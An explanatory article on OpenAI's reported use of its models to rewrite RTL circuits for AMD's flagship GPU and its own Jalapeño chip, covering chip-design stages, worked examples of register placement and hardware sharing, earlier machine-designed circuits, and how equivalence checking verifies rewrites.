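# OpenAI's claim of a year of chip-design progress in under five months

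## What OpenAI announced, and how a chip is designed

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its AI models had made roughly a year of progress on a chip design in less than five months. The design is for the flagship graphics processing unit (GPU) of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American company that designs processors for personal computers and data centres. Companies train and run most large AI models on GPUs, and AMD competes with the much larger Nvidia to sell them.

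OpenAI published the claim in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which also reports results on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models, and on small processors that follow the open RISC-V standard. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, worded the AMD claim slightly differently, as "roughly an additional year of progress" (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Lisa Su Says Amd News Shows 14% PPA Gain With OpenAI*).

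According to the fullest press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news portal ifeng, OpenAI reported the following about AMD:

- The models rewrote circuits in key IP blocks of the flagship GPU and improved some of them by up to 14% in PPA. An IP block (the letters stand for "intellectual property") is a reusable piece of chip design, such as a multiplier array or a cache controller. PPA is power, performance and area, the three quantities by which engineers judge a circuit design.
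- The work took less than five months, and OpenAI equated it with design progress that ordinarily takes about a year.
- AMD has built some of the changes into a design that it recently sent for manufacture. It has put others into production design files for later versions.
- AMD also verified single-digit percentage gains in PPA on key blocks of its next-generation flagship CPU (central processing unit, the general-purpose processor of a computer).

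The 14% is the best result on some blocks, so the improvement across a whole GPU is a good deal smaller. That qualification soon disappeared. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the figure to the entire design in its title, though the line beneath says the year's worth of development was "allegedly condensed" into under five months. Both of OpenAI's headline numbers also need a baseline for comparison. For the 14%, it is an earlier design that AMD's engineers had already polished for years, according to another Chinese report, 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026). For the year, it is the time that ordinary work would have taken, which nobody can observe directly.

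The statement about manufacture is probably better evidence than either number. A company that sends a faulty circuit to the factory loses months, so AMD's engineers must have trusted these changes enough to take that risk. But "some" changes could mean two small edits or two hundred, and it is unclear which chip contains them. 快科技 reported on 21 November that observers had guessed that the changes were for AMD's coming RDNA 5, CDNA 5 and Zen 6 generations. AMD had not confirmed any product by then.

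Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, posted that she was "proud of these fantastic results" and credited engineers at both companies. She gave no percentage and no length of time. Press accounts attribute the claim of a year's progress to OpenAI or to Brockman, so on the public record it is OpenAI's figure. The public also learned of the CPU result from OpenAI, although AMD verified it. Cole took Su's message as a sign that AMD treats the project as an engineering collaboration rather than a one-off demonstration. That is a lot to infer from one sentence, although Su's own engineers could have told her if the results were poor.

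### From architecture to a working chip

Chip design starts with architecture. Architects decide what the chip has to do and which large parts it needs. For an AI GPU, they choose how many units will multiply matrices (the grids of numbers that make up most of a neural network), how much memory will sit beside those units, which number formats the units will support and how many watts the chip may draw. They test these choices in software models that estimate speed long before any circuit exists. The next level of detail is microarchitecture, the plan of how each block does its job. For example, a microarchitect might decide whether a multiplier delivers its result after one or two ticks of the clock, a signal that times the chip's operations and ticks around two billion times a second in a modern GPU.

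Engineers then write the design as RTL, short for register-transfer level. RTL is code, here in the language SystemVerilog, that specifies what a circuit computes and stores in each clock cycle. The registers of the name are small stores that hold bits from one tick to the next. Take this line:

`acc <= acc + a * b`

Inside a block of code that runs on the clock, the line describes a circuit that multiplies two numbers at every tick and adds the product to a running total. The circuit's parts all work at once, although the line looks like software that a processor would step through. The line doesn't specify how the circuit multiplies. Many designs give the same answer but differ in size, delay and power. An engineer can let the design tools choose one or write out the multiplier's inner structure by hand, which can be worth the trouble for blocks that a chip repeats thousands of times.

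Verification happens during and after the writing of RTL. Verification engineers simulate the circuit on many inputs and compare its outputs with those of a trusted reference model. When a working circuit is rewritten, they can also use equivalence checking, a mathematical check that the new version behaves like the original.

The next step, synthesis, automatically translates RTL into logic gates from a factory's library. The library is a catalogue of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. These include gates that compute AND or NOT and registers that hold one bit, each in several sizes. Because the factory supplies the area, delay and power draw of every cell, synthesis gives engineers their first detailed estimates of how good a design is. One of these is the standard-cell area, which is the total area of the cells a circuit uses, before wiring and layout are counted. A few specialised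 firms, such as Synopsys, sell the electronic design automation (EDA) tools used for synthesis and most of the later steps, including layout and checking.

Synthesis produces a list of gates and the connections between them, but no positions. Placement software then gives each gate a position on the silicon, and routing software lays out the metal wires that join the gates, in a stack of many layers. On a large GPU, this means arranging more than a hundred billion transistors, the switches that make up gates. Wires take up room, slow signals down and use power, so a circuit that looked small and fast after synthesis can lose part of its advantage if its gates need many long connections.

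With the wires in place, engineers can check timing properly. A signal that leaves one register must pass through all the gates on its path and reach the next register before the clock ticks again. At two billion ticks a second, it has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Suppose a path has 12 gates that take 30 picoseconds each, its wires add 90, and the signal must hold steady at the receiving register for 30 before the tick. The total is 480 picoseconds, so the path passes with 20 to spare. If routing makes the wires longer and their delay rises to 130, the total becomes 520 and the path fails. Timing software does this sum for a vast number of paths, at several temperatures and voltages. To fix a failing path, engineers can use larger, faster gates, which take up more area and use more power, move the gates closer together, or accept a slower clock for the block. They can also rewrite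 the RTL, but then they have to repeat much of the work on that block from verification onwards. Loops of this kind take up a good part of the months spent on a chip.

The design loops end at tape-out, when engineers send the finished chip design to the factory. The name dates from when the files travelled on magnetic tape. The factory uses the files to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto silicon. Manufacturing then takes months. When the first chips come back, engineers begin silicon bring-up, the first testing of manufactured chips. They power the chip on, test its connections to memory, run programs on it, and measure its speed and power draw. Until then, all speed and power figures are estimates. A serious error found at this stage can mean making new masks and waiting months for new chips.

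How long this takes depends on when one starts counting. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, said Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and called that extremely fast. OpenAI (2026) gave nine months from design to production for the same chip, so the two counts must begin or end at different events.

### Where the models worked

According to accounts of the AMD project, the models worked at the RTL stage, rewriting SystemVerilog for circuits that handle calculation, control and data movement. 快科技 reports that Synopsys tools then verified that the circuits' behaviour had not changed. RTL is one of many design stages, but it affects the later ones because a rewrite that needs fewer gates leaves fewer to place, wire and power.

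A proposal can also be checked quickly at this stage. A model can change a block, and the EDA tools can check whether the new version still behaves correctly and estimate its size and speed, all without manufacturing a chip. At the architecture stage there is much less to check a proposal against, since a poor choice of memory size, for example, may not become apparent until customers run their programs.

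The AMD changes that are furthest along have passed tape-out. AMD had only "recently" sent that design off by mid-November, and manufacture takes long enough that the chip is unlikely to have gone through bring-up by then. The gains OpenAI reported for it are therefore almost certainly estimates from design tools. Jalapeño is further along, as OpenAI's engineers confirmed the improvements to that chip during bring-up, according to 凤凰网科技.

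### What ties the two companies together

OpenAI is one of AMD's most important customers and may become one of its large shareholders. On 6 October 2025 the companies announced an agreement for OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. Data-centre companies measure large orders by the electricity the hardware will draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Goldman (2025) reported in *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal* that AMD's shares were up 28% by midday.

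In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to OpenAI's announcement, the first portion vests, or becomes usable, when the first gigawatt goes into operation, and further portions vest as purchases grow towards 6 gigawatts. According to AMD's release, vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach certain targets and OpenAI to meet the technical and commercial milestones needed for large deployments.

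AMD's shares closed at $530.14 on the day of the chip-design announcement, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026). At that price, the 160 million shares OpenAI would receive if it met every condition would be worth about $85 billion. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, estimate that the equity amounts to a rebate of up to 105% for OpenAI, so at the upper end the shares would be worth more than the hardware costs.

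So OpenAI gains when AMD's share price rises, because the shares it may buy are worth more and the price targets are closer to being met. AMD gains when a leading AI company presents AMD's chips as improving fast. Even if neither company misreported anything, both have a reason to choose the best block, the most flattering baseline and the roundest number from their results. It is less clear whether the announcement moved AMD's share price. The shares rose 5.3% that day, but EconoTimes pointed out that investors also had a report about AMD and the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* to consider, and according to Cole, the shares gained only a little over 0.3% more overnight.

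AMD and OpenAI were working together on engineering before the warrant. *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*, in CRN Asia, recounts that before the October 2025 agreement Su had called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for AMD's MI450 GPU, with "significant feedback" on what the chip should do. At its Advancing AI event in July 2026, AMD described the partnership as moving towards "full-stack co-design", the joint shaping of chips, systems and software. Techzine's *OpenAI gives AMD a boost through partnership* adds that OpenAI had by then spent months with access to Helios, AMD's new system that fills a whole server rack, and that the collaboration extends to the future MI500 GPUs. In Techzine's view, both companies benefit above all from reducing Nvidia's influence. A smaller tie is that OpenAI's Jalapeño chips run in servers with AMD's EPYC processors as hosts, a choice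 that OpenAI's hardware vice-president Robert Ho called "pragmatic" in Roach (2026), *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*.

OpenAI's closeness to AMD makes the claim more believable in one respect. Chip companies guard their RTL, but AMD had better reasons to share it with OpenAI than with almost anyone else. OpenAI also has to run its models on AMD's hardware, so the gain would lower its electricity bill only if it were real.

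Synopsys, whose tools checked the rewritten circuits, also has a commercial stake. In October 2026, about six weeks before the AMD results came out, it agreed with OpenAI to build a specialised model that operates EDA tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). All three companies with a known part in the work therefore had something to sell, but this is no reason to doubt the checks, which AMD relies on to avoid manufacturing faulty chips.

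## How the models rewrite a circuit

Synopsys's tools already optimise every circuit they translate into gates, so a model that rewrites RTL is useful only if it finds savings that this synthesis step misses. Synthesis misses some because it takes much of the RTL as given. It starts from the registers that an engineer wrote and looks for an efficient set of gates to compute the right values between one row of registers and the next. It removes duplicate logic, simplifies expressions and picks larger or smaller cells, but it normally doesn't change which values the circuit stores or how many clock cycles a calculation takes. According to *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, this limits the structures that synthesis can explore, while a model that edits the RTL can change both the route the data takes and its timing.

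Here are two ways of writing the same small calculation in SystemVerilog. Each multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products.

```
// Version A: store the products, add them a cycle later
p0  <= a0 * b0;
p1  <= a1 * b1;
sum <= p0 + p1;

// Version B: multiply and add within one cycle
sum <= a0 * b0 + a1 * b1;
```

The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and the sum of two such products can need 17. Version A therefore has 49 register bits (16 + 16 + 17) and produces its answer after two cycles. Version B has 17 register bits and produces its answer after one, but its clock must be slow enough for a multiplication and an addition to finish in a single cycle. A synthesis tool will not turn version A into version B, because the answer would come out a cycle early and the neighbouring circuits might not be ready for it. Some tools can move registers past a few gates,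 which is called retiming, but this doesn't change the total number of cycles.

RTL is text, so a language model can rewrite a circuit, as can an engineer who knows the neighbouring circuits. The model can use the EDA tools' reports on one version to write the next. OpenAI has not published how many versions its models tried for each block.

### Where to put the registers

AI chips spend much of their time on dot products, in which a circuit multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. 雷峰网 uses a dot product of sixteen pairs of 8-bit integers to explain the choices open to the models. The circuit must add sixteen 16-bit products into one sum.

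The simplest code adds the second product to the first, then the third to that sum, and so on. This makes a chain 15 additions deep, in which each adder waits for the one before it. A tree does the job in four levels: eight adders each combine two products, four adders combine those eight sums, two combine the next four, and one adder finishes. That is still 15 adders. If an addition takes 70 picoseconds, the chain needs 1,050 and the tree 280. (A real chain is somewhat quicker than this, because an adder can start on its lowest digits before the previous one has finished its highest.)

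Good synthesis tools can often turn a chain of integer additions into a tree automatically if no registers separate the additions. Repeating that step gains little, but a model can also move the registers.

Suppose the designers allow two cycles for the dot product, with one row of registers holding the intermediate values. They can place this row before the first level of additions or after any level. Each level halves the number of values and makes each value one bit wider, so placing the row later means it holds fewer bits but leaves more work in the first cycle. Assume that a multiplication takes 280 picoseconds, each level of additions takes 70, and passing a value from one register to the next adds 40.

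| Position of the registers | Register bits | Slowest cycle (picoseconds) | Fastest possible clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first level | 16 × 16 = 256 | 320 | 3.13 |
| After the first level | 8 × 17 = 136 | 390 | 2.56 |
| After the second level | 4 × 18 = 72 | 460 | 2.17 |
| After the third level | 2 × 19 = 38 | 530 | 1.89 |
| After the fourth level | 1 × 20 = 20 | 600 | 1.67 |

With the registers after the fourth level, the circuit stores only the finished sum, so the calculation takes one cycle instead of two. The other four arrangements need a 20-bit register for the final result in addition to the bits in the table.

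A register cell that stores one bit is several times the size of a simple gate, and it uses some power every clock cycle, even when its value doesn't change. A designer would therefore like to put the registers as late as the clock permits. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives Jalapeño's clock speed as 1.70 GHz in OpenAI's laboratories, with 1.80 GHz planned. At 1.70 GHz, a cycle lasts 588 picoseconds. In the example, registers after the third level would meet that limit with 58 picoseconds to spare and hold 38 bits instead of 256. Registers after the fourth level would exceed it by 12 picoseconds.

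Now suppose a slightly different multiplier takes 250 picoseconds instead of 280. With the registers after the third level, this doesn't help, because that cycle was already short enough. If the designer also moves the registers to the end, the whole calculation takes 570 picoseconds and fits into one cycle. The circuit then needs 38 fewer register bits and delivers its answer a cycle sooner. Neither change is worth making without the other, and a synthesis tool would not normally choose a faster multiplier for a cycle that has time to spare. A large design has many such pairs. Engineers can find them, but they have to try each one, and a model can make far more attempts in a week than an engineer can.

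### Sharing hardware and changing the arithmetic

If two multiplications never happen in the same cycle, one multiplier can do both, with selectors in front of it to choose which numbers go in. Whether this saves anything depends on what is shared. As rough sizes, the logic that adds one pair of bits takes 5 units, a selector for one bit takes 2, and an AND gate takes 1. A 20-bit adder is then about 100 units, and sharing it requires selectors on 40 input bits, which take 80 units. That saves only about 20 units, and the extra wires may cancel the saving. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 adding cells, about 344 units, but only 16 input bits. Its selectors take 32 units, so sharing it saves more than 300.

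A synthesis tool can share hardware between two operations in simple cases, such as when they are in different branches of the same "if". Often, though, two operations never happen at the same time because of control logic elsewhere in the chip. The tool usually cannot prove this, so it builds a separate circuit for each. A person or model that understands the control logic can write the shared version directly, but sharing adds selectors that delay the signal and requires more control logic.

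Designers can also change the arithmetic itself. To add two 64-bit numbers by the method taught at school, a circuit works from the lowest digit upwards, and a carry may travel through 63 positions. Faster adders work out carries for groups of positions at once and then merge the groups. Each merge takes a small piece of logic. One arrangement needs 63 merges in a line. The Sklansky adder needs 192 but is only six merges deep, so it is much faster and much larger. The Brent–Kung adder lies between them, with 120 merges and a depth of about ten. There are vastly more arrangements than these textbook ones, and the best one depends on how much time the rest of the path leaves for the addition.

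Most of the circuits that OpenAI's models changed in Jalapeño handle floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits along with a scale. Designers have less freedom with these than with integers because the circuit rounds after each operation. Suppose a circuit keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds to 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Rearranging a chain of additions into a tree can therefore change the answer. According to 雷峰网, a rewrite must also preserve how the circuit handles infinities, error flags and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Designers have more freedom inside a single adder or multiplier, where they can use any structure that gives the same rounded result for every input.

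### The changes in Jalapeño

Neither AMD nor OpenAI has disclosed which circuits changed in AMD's GPU, or how. OpenAI has been more specific about Jalapeño. *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes changes to the two parts of the chip that do most of the calculating.

In the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers in parallel, the savings came from floating-point adders and multipliers, number-format conversion, circuits that combine many values into one, and circuits for special functions. The models tried other logic structures and changed how the calculations were divided into cycles. This let operations share hardware and reduced the amount of intermediate data stored. The dot-product example uses the same techniques, but OpenAI has not released the vector unit code that would show them.

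In the matrix unit, the models redesigned a multiplier so that it produces its result in one cycle instead of two, and reduced its standard-cell area after synthesis by about 15%. They also made an adder about 15% smaller while keeping its delay at two cycles.

The multiplier is the more surprising of the two because a faster circuit usually has to be larger. At 1.70 GHz, the old design had up to 1,176 picoseconds to finish, and the new one has 588. Going from two cycles to one removes the registers in the middle, which may account for much of the saved area. The logic fits into half the time either because the old multiplier left much of its two cycles unused or because the new one is much faster internally. 雷峰网 points out that there is no way to tell which without the lists of gates before and after, which OpenAI has not published. The adder's saving cannot have come from dropping a cycle,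 so the models must have found smaller logic, a better place for the registers, or both.

OpenAI's design team estimates that the changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. The matrix unit estimate implies that the models changed a lot of that unit. If every circuit they redesigned had shrunk by 15%, those circuits would have to make up two-thirds of the unit's area for the unit to shrink by 10%. If the models redesigned less than that, some changes must have saved more than the two OpenAI described.

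Bring-up confirmed that the changed circuits work, but the size of the savings is an estimate, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits to compare. The estimate is fairly safe, since adding up the cells in two versions of a design is much easier than predicting their speed or power draw. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team used the savings to fit more computing performance into the chip. If each matrix unit were 10% smaller, about 11% more of them would fit in the same cell area.

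OpenAI had given another figure in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of the talk, lists PPA gains over a human baseline "such as 56 percent on a BF16 multiply", next to the same 10% for the matrix unit. BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI. It is unclear whether the 56% refers to power, speed, area or some mixture. OpenAI may have multiplied area by the number of cycles. On that measure, a multiplier that is 15% smaller and takes half as many cycles would score 57.5% better (1 − 0.85 × 0.5), close to the reported 56%. This is a guess, and the 15% and 56% figures may belong to different multipliers. The same change could plausibly be reported as a gain of 15% or of more than 50%, so a PPA percentage is hard to interpret without its formula.

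According to the talk, the team used XLS, an open-source hardware language that began at Google. Engineers describe a calculation in XLS, and the compiler places the registers to suit a chosen clock speed or number of cycles. They can then try a different division into cycles by changing a setting, whereas in SystemVerilog they would have to rewrite the block. ServeTheHome reports that major changes went in up to the day the team froze the RTL. A language like XLS makes late changes easier, so it probably helped here. In the AMD work, by contrast, the models edited SystemVerilog directly.

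Press accounts disagree about which model OpenAI used when the Jalapeño work began in early 2025. 凤凰网科技 names GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model from 2024. 雷峰网 names o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January 2025 and trained to work through problems at length before answering. 日本時事新聞 mentions only "early models", and the speakers at Hot Chips referred to an internal model. The team may have used both GPT-4o and o3-mini, since both existed at the time. The disagreement matters for judging how fast this ability is growing, because o3-mini was much stronger than GPT-4o at mathematics and code. However, the models of early 2025 may not have produced the best changes, because the team kept revising the RTL later in the year.

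### Whether engineers would have found the same changes

Greg Brockman discussed the savings before the chip was manufactured. In an episode of *The OpenAI Podcast*, he described taking components that people had already optimised and said the team would "just pour compute into it". He said the model then found its own optimisations, and he spoke of "massive area reductions" (reported in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). Blockchain.News' *AI Models Deliver Major Performance Gains in Chip Design* dates a post of his on the same subject to 13 October 2025. ServeTheHome puts the tape-out in late 2025, so the reductions he described were figures from design tools.

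Brockman said he did not think any of the changes were beyond human designers. When OpenAI's experts looked at a change afterwards, they usually said it was already on their list, but about twenty places down, and that they would have needed another month to get to it.

By this account, the models mainly supplied labour in 2025. A team with a fixed tape-out date stops improving a block when time runs out, leaving its lowest-priority ideas untried. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Brockman's remarks and describes the work as a search for better combinations of parameters within a framework that engineers had set. That description may be too narrow. A search over parameters could determine how many cycles a multiplier takes, especially in XLS, but OpenAI's later account also includes new logic structures and hardware shared between operations, which an engineer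 or a model has to write.

Brockman's explanation is harder to apply to AMD. Jalapeño was a first chip on a short schedule, so good ideas were bound to be left over. AMD's engineers had worked on their GPU blocks for years, and 雷峰网 says that on mature designs even another 1% or 2% takes great effort. An idea worth 14% is unlikely to have stayed twentieth on a list through several generations of products. Perhaps the block with the best result had received less attention, or perhaps the newer models find things that experienced engineers overlook. AMD's engineers could settle this by saying which changes they had already thought of, but they have not done so publicly.

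### Earlier machine-made circuits

Machines had designed arithmetic circuits for commercial chips well before this. PrefixRL, which NVIDIA researchers presented in 2021, designs adders and similar circuits by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program adds or removes merges in an adder's carry logic, one at a time. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that the program receives a reward when the design meets its timing limit with as little area and power as possible. One of its 64-bit adders took up 25% less area than an equivalent adder from industry-standard design tools.

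Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, called the resulting layouts "bizarre" and said they were 20% to 30% better than human designs. In 2022 NVIDIA said that its Hopper GPU contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. A leading GPU therefore included such circuits before AMD's tape-out did.

PrefixRL's 25% can't be compared directly with the 15% that OpenAI reported for its adder, because the baselines differ. NVIDIA compared its 64-bit adder with the output of a design tool, while OpenAI compared its own with a circuit that its engineers had already tuned. The larger difference is that PrefixRL can rearrange only carry logic and related structures. It could not have exploited the fact that two operations never coincide, or moved a register one level further on to save hardware. A language model can in principle rewrite any part of a chip that engineers describe in code, including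 the control logic around the arithmetic. This wider scope allows larger gains, but it also creates more ways to break the circuit.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is closer to OpenAI's method. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google gave it an arithmetic circuit from the matrix unit of its TPU (tensor processing unit, the company's own AI chip), written in Verilog, the predecessor of SystemVerilog. The circuit was already highly optimised, but AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits. Google's designers confirmed that the new version was correct and put it into an upcoming TPU.

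DeepMind gave no percentage for this change and acknowledged that synthesis tools had independently made the same improvement later in the process. The change tidied the RTL, but the manufactured circuit would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve. A saving measured in the code may therefore yield no saving on the chip. OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño avoid this problem because they count the cells that remain after both versions have been synthesized.

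## How a rewritten circuit is checked

A smaller circuit is useful only if it still does the old one's job, so engineers check a rewrite's behaviour before its size, power use and timing. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) describes a system whose AI agents rewrite RTL to save power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a circuit. A checking tool first tries to prove that each rewrite behaves like the original. If the proof fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. The system then synthesizes the verified code and simulates it on a sample workload. It keeps a rewrite only if it uses less power than the last accepted version, is at most 10% larger than the original and meets its timing target. After ten attempts without success, the system discards the agent's changes.

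In OpenAI's work with AMD, Synopsys tools checked the circuits' behaviour and assessed how the changes affected power, performance and area (PPA), according to webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026). OpenAI has not said how many candidates failed the checks or which checks it ran, which matters because the available checks differ in what they can prove.

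### When the registers stay put

If a model replaces the adder between two rows of registers and leaves the registers unchanged, engineers can use combinational equivalence checking, which compares only the logic between registers. The tool pairs each register in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, then checks whether any combination of input bits would make the two store different values.

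The tool connects both versions to the same inputs and passes the problem to a solver, a program that works out whether their outputs could ever differ. It can't try every input, because a dot product of sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers has 256 input bits, which allow about 10<sup>77</sup> combinations. The solver can rule out huge groups of inputs at once, for example by showing that a difference would require some bit to be both 0 and 1. If a difference is possible, the solver produces a counterexample, an input for which the outputs differ, which an engineer or a model can use to find the mistake.

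A successful proof covers every input, including those no tester would have thought to try. Some proofs are difficult, and those for multipliers are notoriously so. Two multipliers with different structures have few internal signals in common, so the solver can't easily break the comparison into small steps.

Engineers also use equivalence checking after synthesis, to check that the gates match the RTL. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) calls this the method's most common use and notes that earlier combinational tools needed designs with matching registers. Many of the changes in Jalapeño broke this match because the models divided calculations into cycles differently.

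### When the registers move

Sequential equivalence checking compares what two circuits do over time. Both start from reset and receive the same inputs in every cycle. The tool tries to prove that their outputs will always match, even if their registers hold different values.

Suppose the old circuit stores two bits, `a` and `b`, and computes `a AND b` in the next cycle. The new circuit computes the AND first and stores only the result, `c`, which saves a register. The old circuit has no register to compare with `c`, so the tool tries to prove the rule that `c` always equals `a AND b`. It checks that the rule holds at reset, and then that if the rule holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. Together these checks prove the rule for a run of any length. But if `a` and `b` both start at 1 and `c` starts at 0, the first check fails, because the two circuits would disagree just after reset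 even though the new logic is right.

Rules like this one are fairly easy to check. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) explains that checking one is coNP-complete, the same difficulty class as combinational equivalence checking. General sequential checking is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. One reason is that the tool has to work out which states a circuit can reach. Every register bit doubles the number of possible states, so 38 bits allow about 275 billion, and a large GPU block has many thousands of bits. A counterexample may also be a long sequence of inputs instead of a single one. The paper warns that techniques for moved registers can fail when the logic has also been restructured. OpenAI's models both moved registers and restructured logic.

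Some combinations of register values never occur when a circuit runs. For example, a controller with four modes might use four register bits, exactly one of which is 1 at any time. Twelve of the sixteen possible patterns then never appear, and a rewritten circuit can behave in any way on those twelve, which often allows smaller logic. A combinational check treats the registers as free inputs, so it covers all sixteen patterns and might reject a correct circuit. A sequential check can accept the circuit by proving that the twelve unused patterns can't be reached from reset.

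*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system whose agents turn lists of gates back into readable RTL. The system normally uses combinational checks and switches to sequential ones when a rewrite is correct only for reachable states. On the designs in the paper, the two final proofs of a run together took a median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds. Sequential proofs still limit the size of design the system can handle, according to the paper.

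A tool may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample, leaving it unknown whether the rewrite is correct. Engineers can then split the block into smaller pieces, or supply rules that connect the old registers with the new ones. They can also settle for a bounded proof, which shows only that the two versions agree for, say, the first 50 cycles after reset.

An automated search has the simpler option of dropping the candidate and generating another. The benchmark in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for AI-written RTL, treats a timeout in the sequential check as a failure and does not measure that candidate's size or speed. This is safe but probably loses some good designs, especially unusual ones, which tend to be harder to prove.

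### A fault that appears only during a pause

A strict sequential check would reject Jalapeño's new multiplier, which produces its answer one cycle earlier than the old one. Engineers can set the tool to allow for the shift, but the proof then covers only the arithmetic. They still have to show that the neighbouring circuits can handle the earlier answer.

Many circuits exchange data with their neighbours through a valid-ready handshake. The sender turns on a "valid" signal when it has data to send, and the receiver turns on a "ready" signal when it can accept data. An item passes at a clock tick when both signals are on. If the receiver isn't ready, the sender must hold the item until it is. 雷峰网 uses this interface to explain how removing a register can lose data.

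Suppose a block passes items from a source to a receiver. When the receiver pauses, the signal reaches the source one cycle late, so one more item arrives. The original block has an output register and a spare register that catches this extra item. A model removes the spare register because it is almost always empty.

| Cycle | Receiver ready? | Item arriving | Original: output register | Original: spare register | Rewrite: output register |
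|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A | empty | empty | empty |
| 2 | Yes | B | A | empty | A |
| 3 | No | C | B | empty | B |
| 4 | Yes | none | B | C | C |
| 5 | Yes | D | C | empty | empty |
| 6 | Yes | E | D | empty | D |

Whenever the receiver is ready, it takes whatever is in the output register. It gets A, B, C and D from the original block but only A, C and D from the rewrite, because C overwrites B during the pause in cycle 3.

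If the receiver never pauses, the two versions behave identically in every cycle, so a test could send a billion items through the rewritten circuit, check every value and find nothing wrong. Verification engineers know to include pauses in their tests, so they would probably catch this particular fault in minutes.

Other faults appear only after a rarer coincidence. Suppose one appears only after the receiver has paused for 16 cycles in a row, and a random test has a one-in-ten chance of pausing it in each cycle. The chance of a pause in all of 16 given cycles is one in 10<sup>16</sup>. A simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second would need about 30,000 years to run that many cycles. An engineer can write a test for the fault directly, but only if they already suspect it.

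A sequential proof covers every pattern of pauses that its assumptions allow. Engineers need these assumptions to keep the tool from exploring inputs that the rest of the chip never produces. But if they assume that the receiver is always ready, the tool will prove the faulty rewrite correct. An equivalence check also compares the new circuit only with the original, so a rewrite that passes keeps any mistakes in the old circuit.

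The number of failed candidates would be more informative if the public also knew which checks OpenAI used. With complete proofs and sound assumptions, a model could propose a million circuits with little risk that a faulty one would pass. If some checks relied on simulation, each additional candidate would add to the chance of a rare fault going unnoticed.

### Cost and timing after layout

Once a rewrite has passed its behaviour checks, engineers need to know how much of its saving will survive placement and routing.

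The shared 8-bit multiplier in the earlier example saved 312 units of area after accounting for the selectors. Suppose one of the two circuits that use it is on the far side of the block. Its 16 input bits have to travel to the multiplier, and the 16 bits of the result have to travel back. Long wires weaken and slow a signal, so layout software adds buffers, which are small gates that pass the signal on at full strength. If each of the 32 wires needs four buffers of 2 units each, the buffers take up 256 units. The saving falls to 56 units, and the longer path may also be too slow.

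The block may also shrink by less than its cells do. Placement software leaves gaps between cells to make room for wires, and in a crowded block the wires may determine the size. In that case, removing cells saves some power but little space.

Shortening one path may barely raise the clock speed, because the slowest path sets the speed for the whole block. Suppose a model shortens a multiplier's path from 580 picoseconds to 480, about 17%, while the path through the rounding logic stays at 570. The clock can then run less than 2% faster, because the rounding logic is now the slowest path. Engineers can still use the multiplier's spare time by giving it smaller, slower gates, which save area and power.

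*GateTruth* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model reduced a benchmark circuit to 55.3% of its original area and 36.9% of its power, but made its timing 1.555 nanoseconds worse. That is more than two and a half cycles of Jalapeño's clock. The benchmark accepted the design because that task rewarded a smaller area and did not penalise lost speed. A chip company could have used the circuit only if it could run that block far more slowly.

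When engineers check timing after routing, they also look for signals that arrive too early. A register's input must stay steady for a moment after the clock ticks, and a new value that arrives too soon can replace the old one before the register has captured it. This is called a hold failure, and a rewrite can cause one by removing logic that delayed the signal. Slowing the clock may allow a chip with a slow path to work, but it doesn't fix a hold failure.

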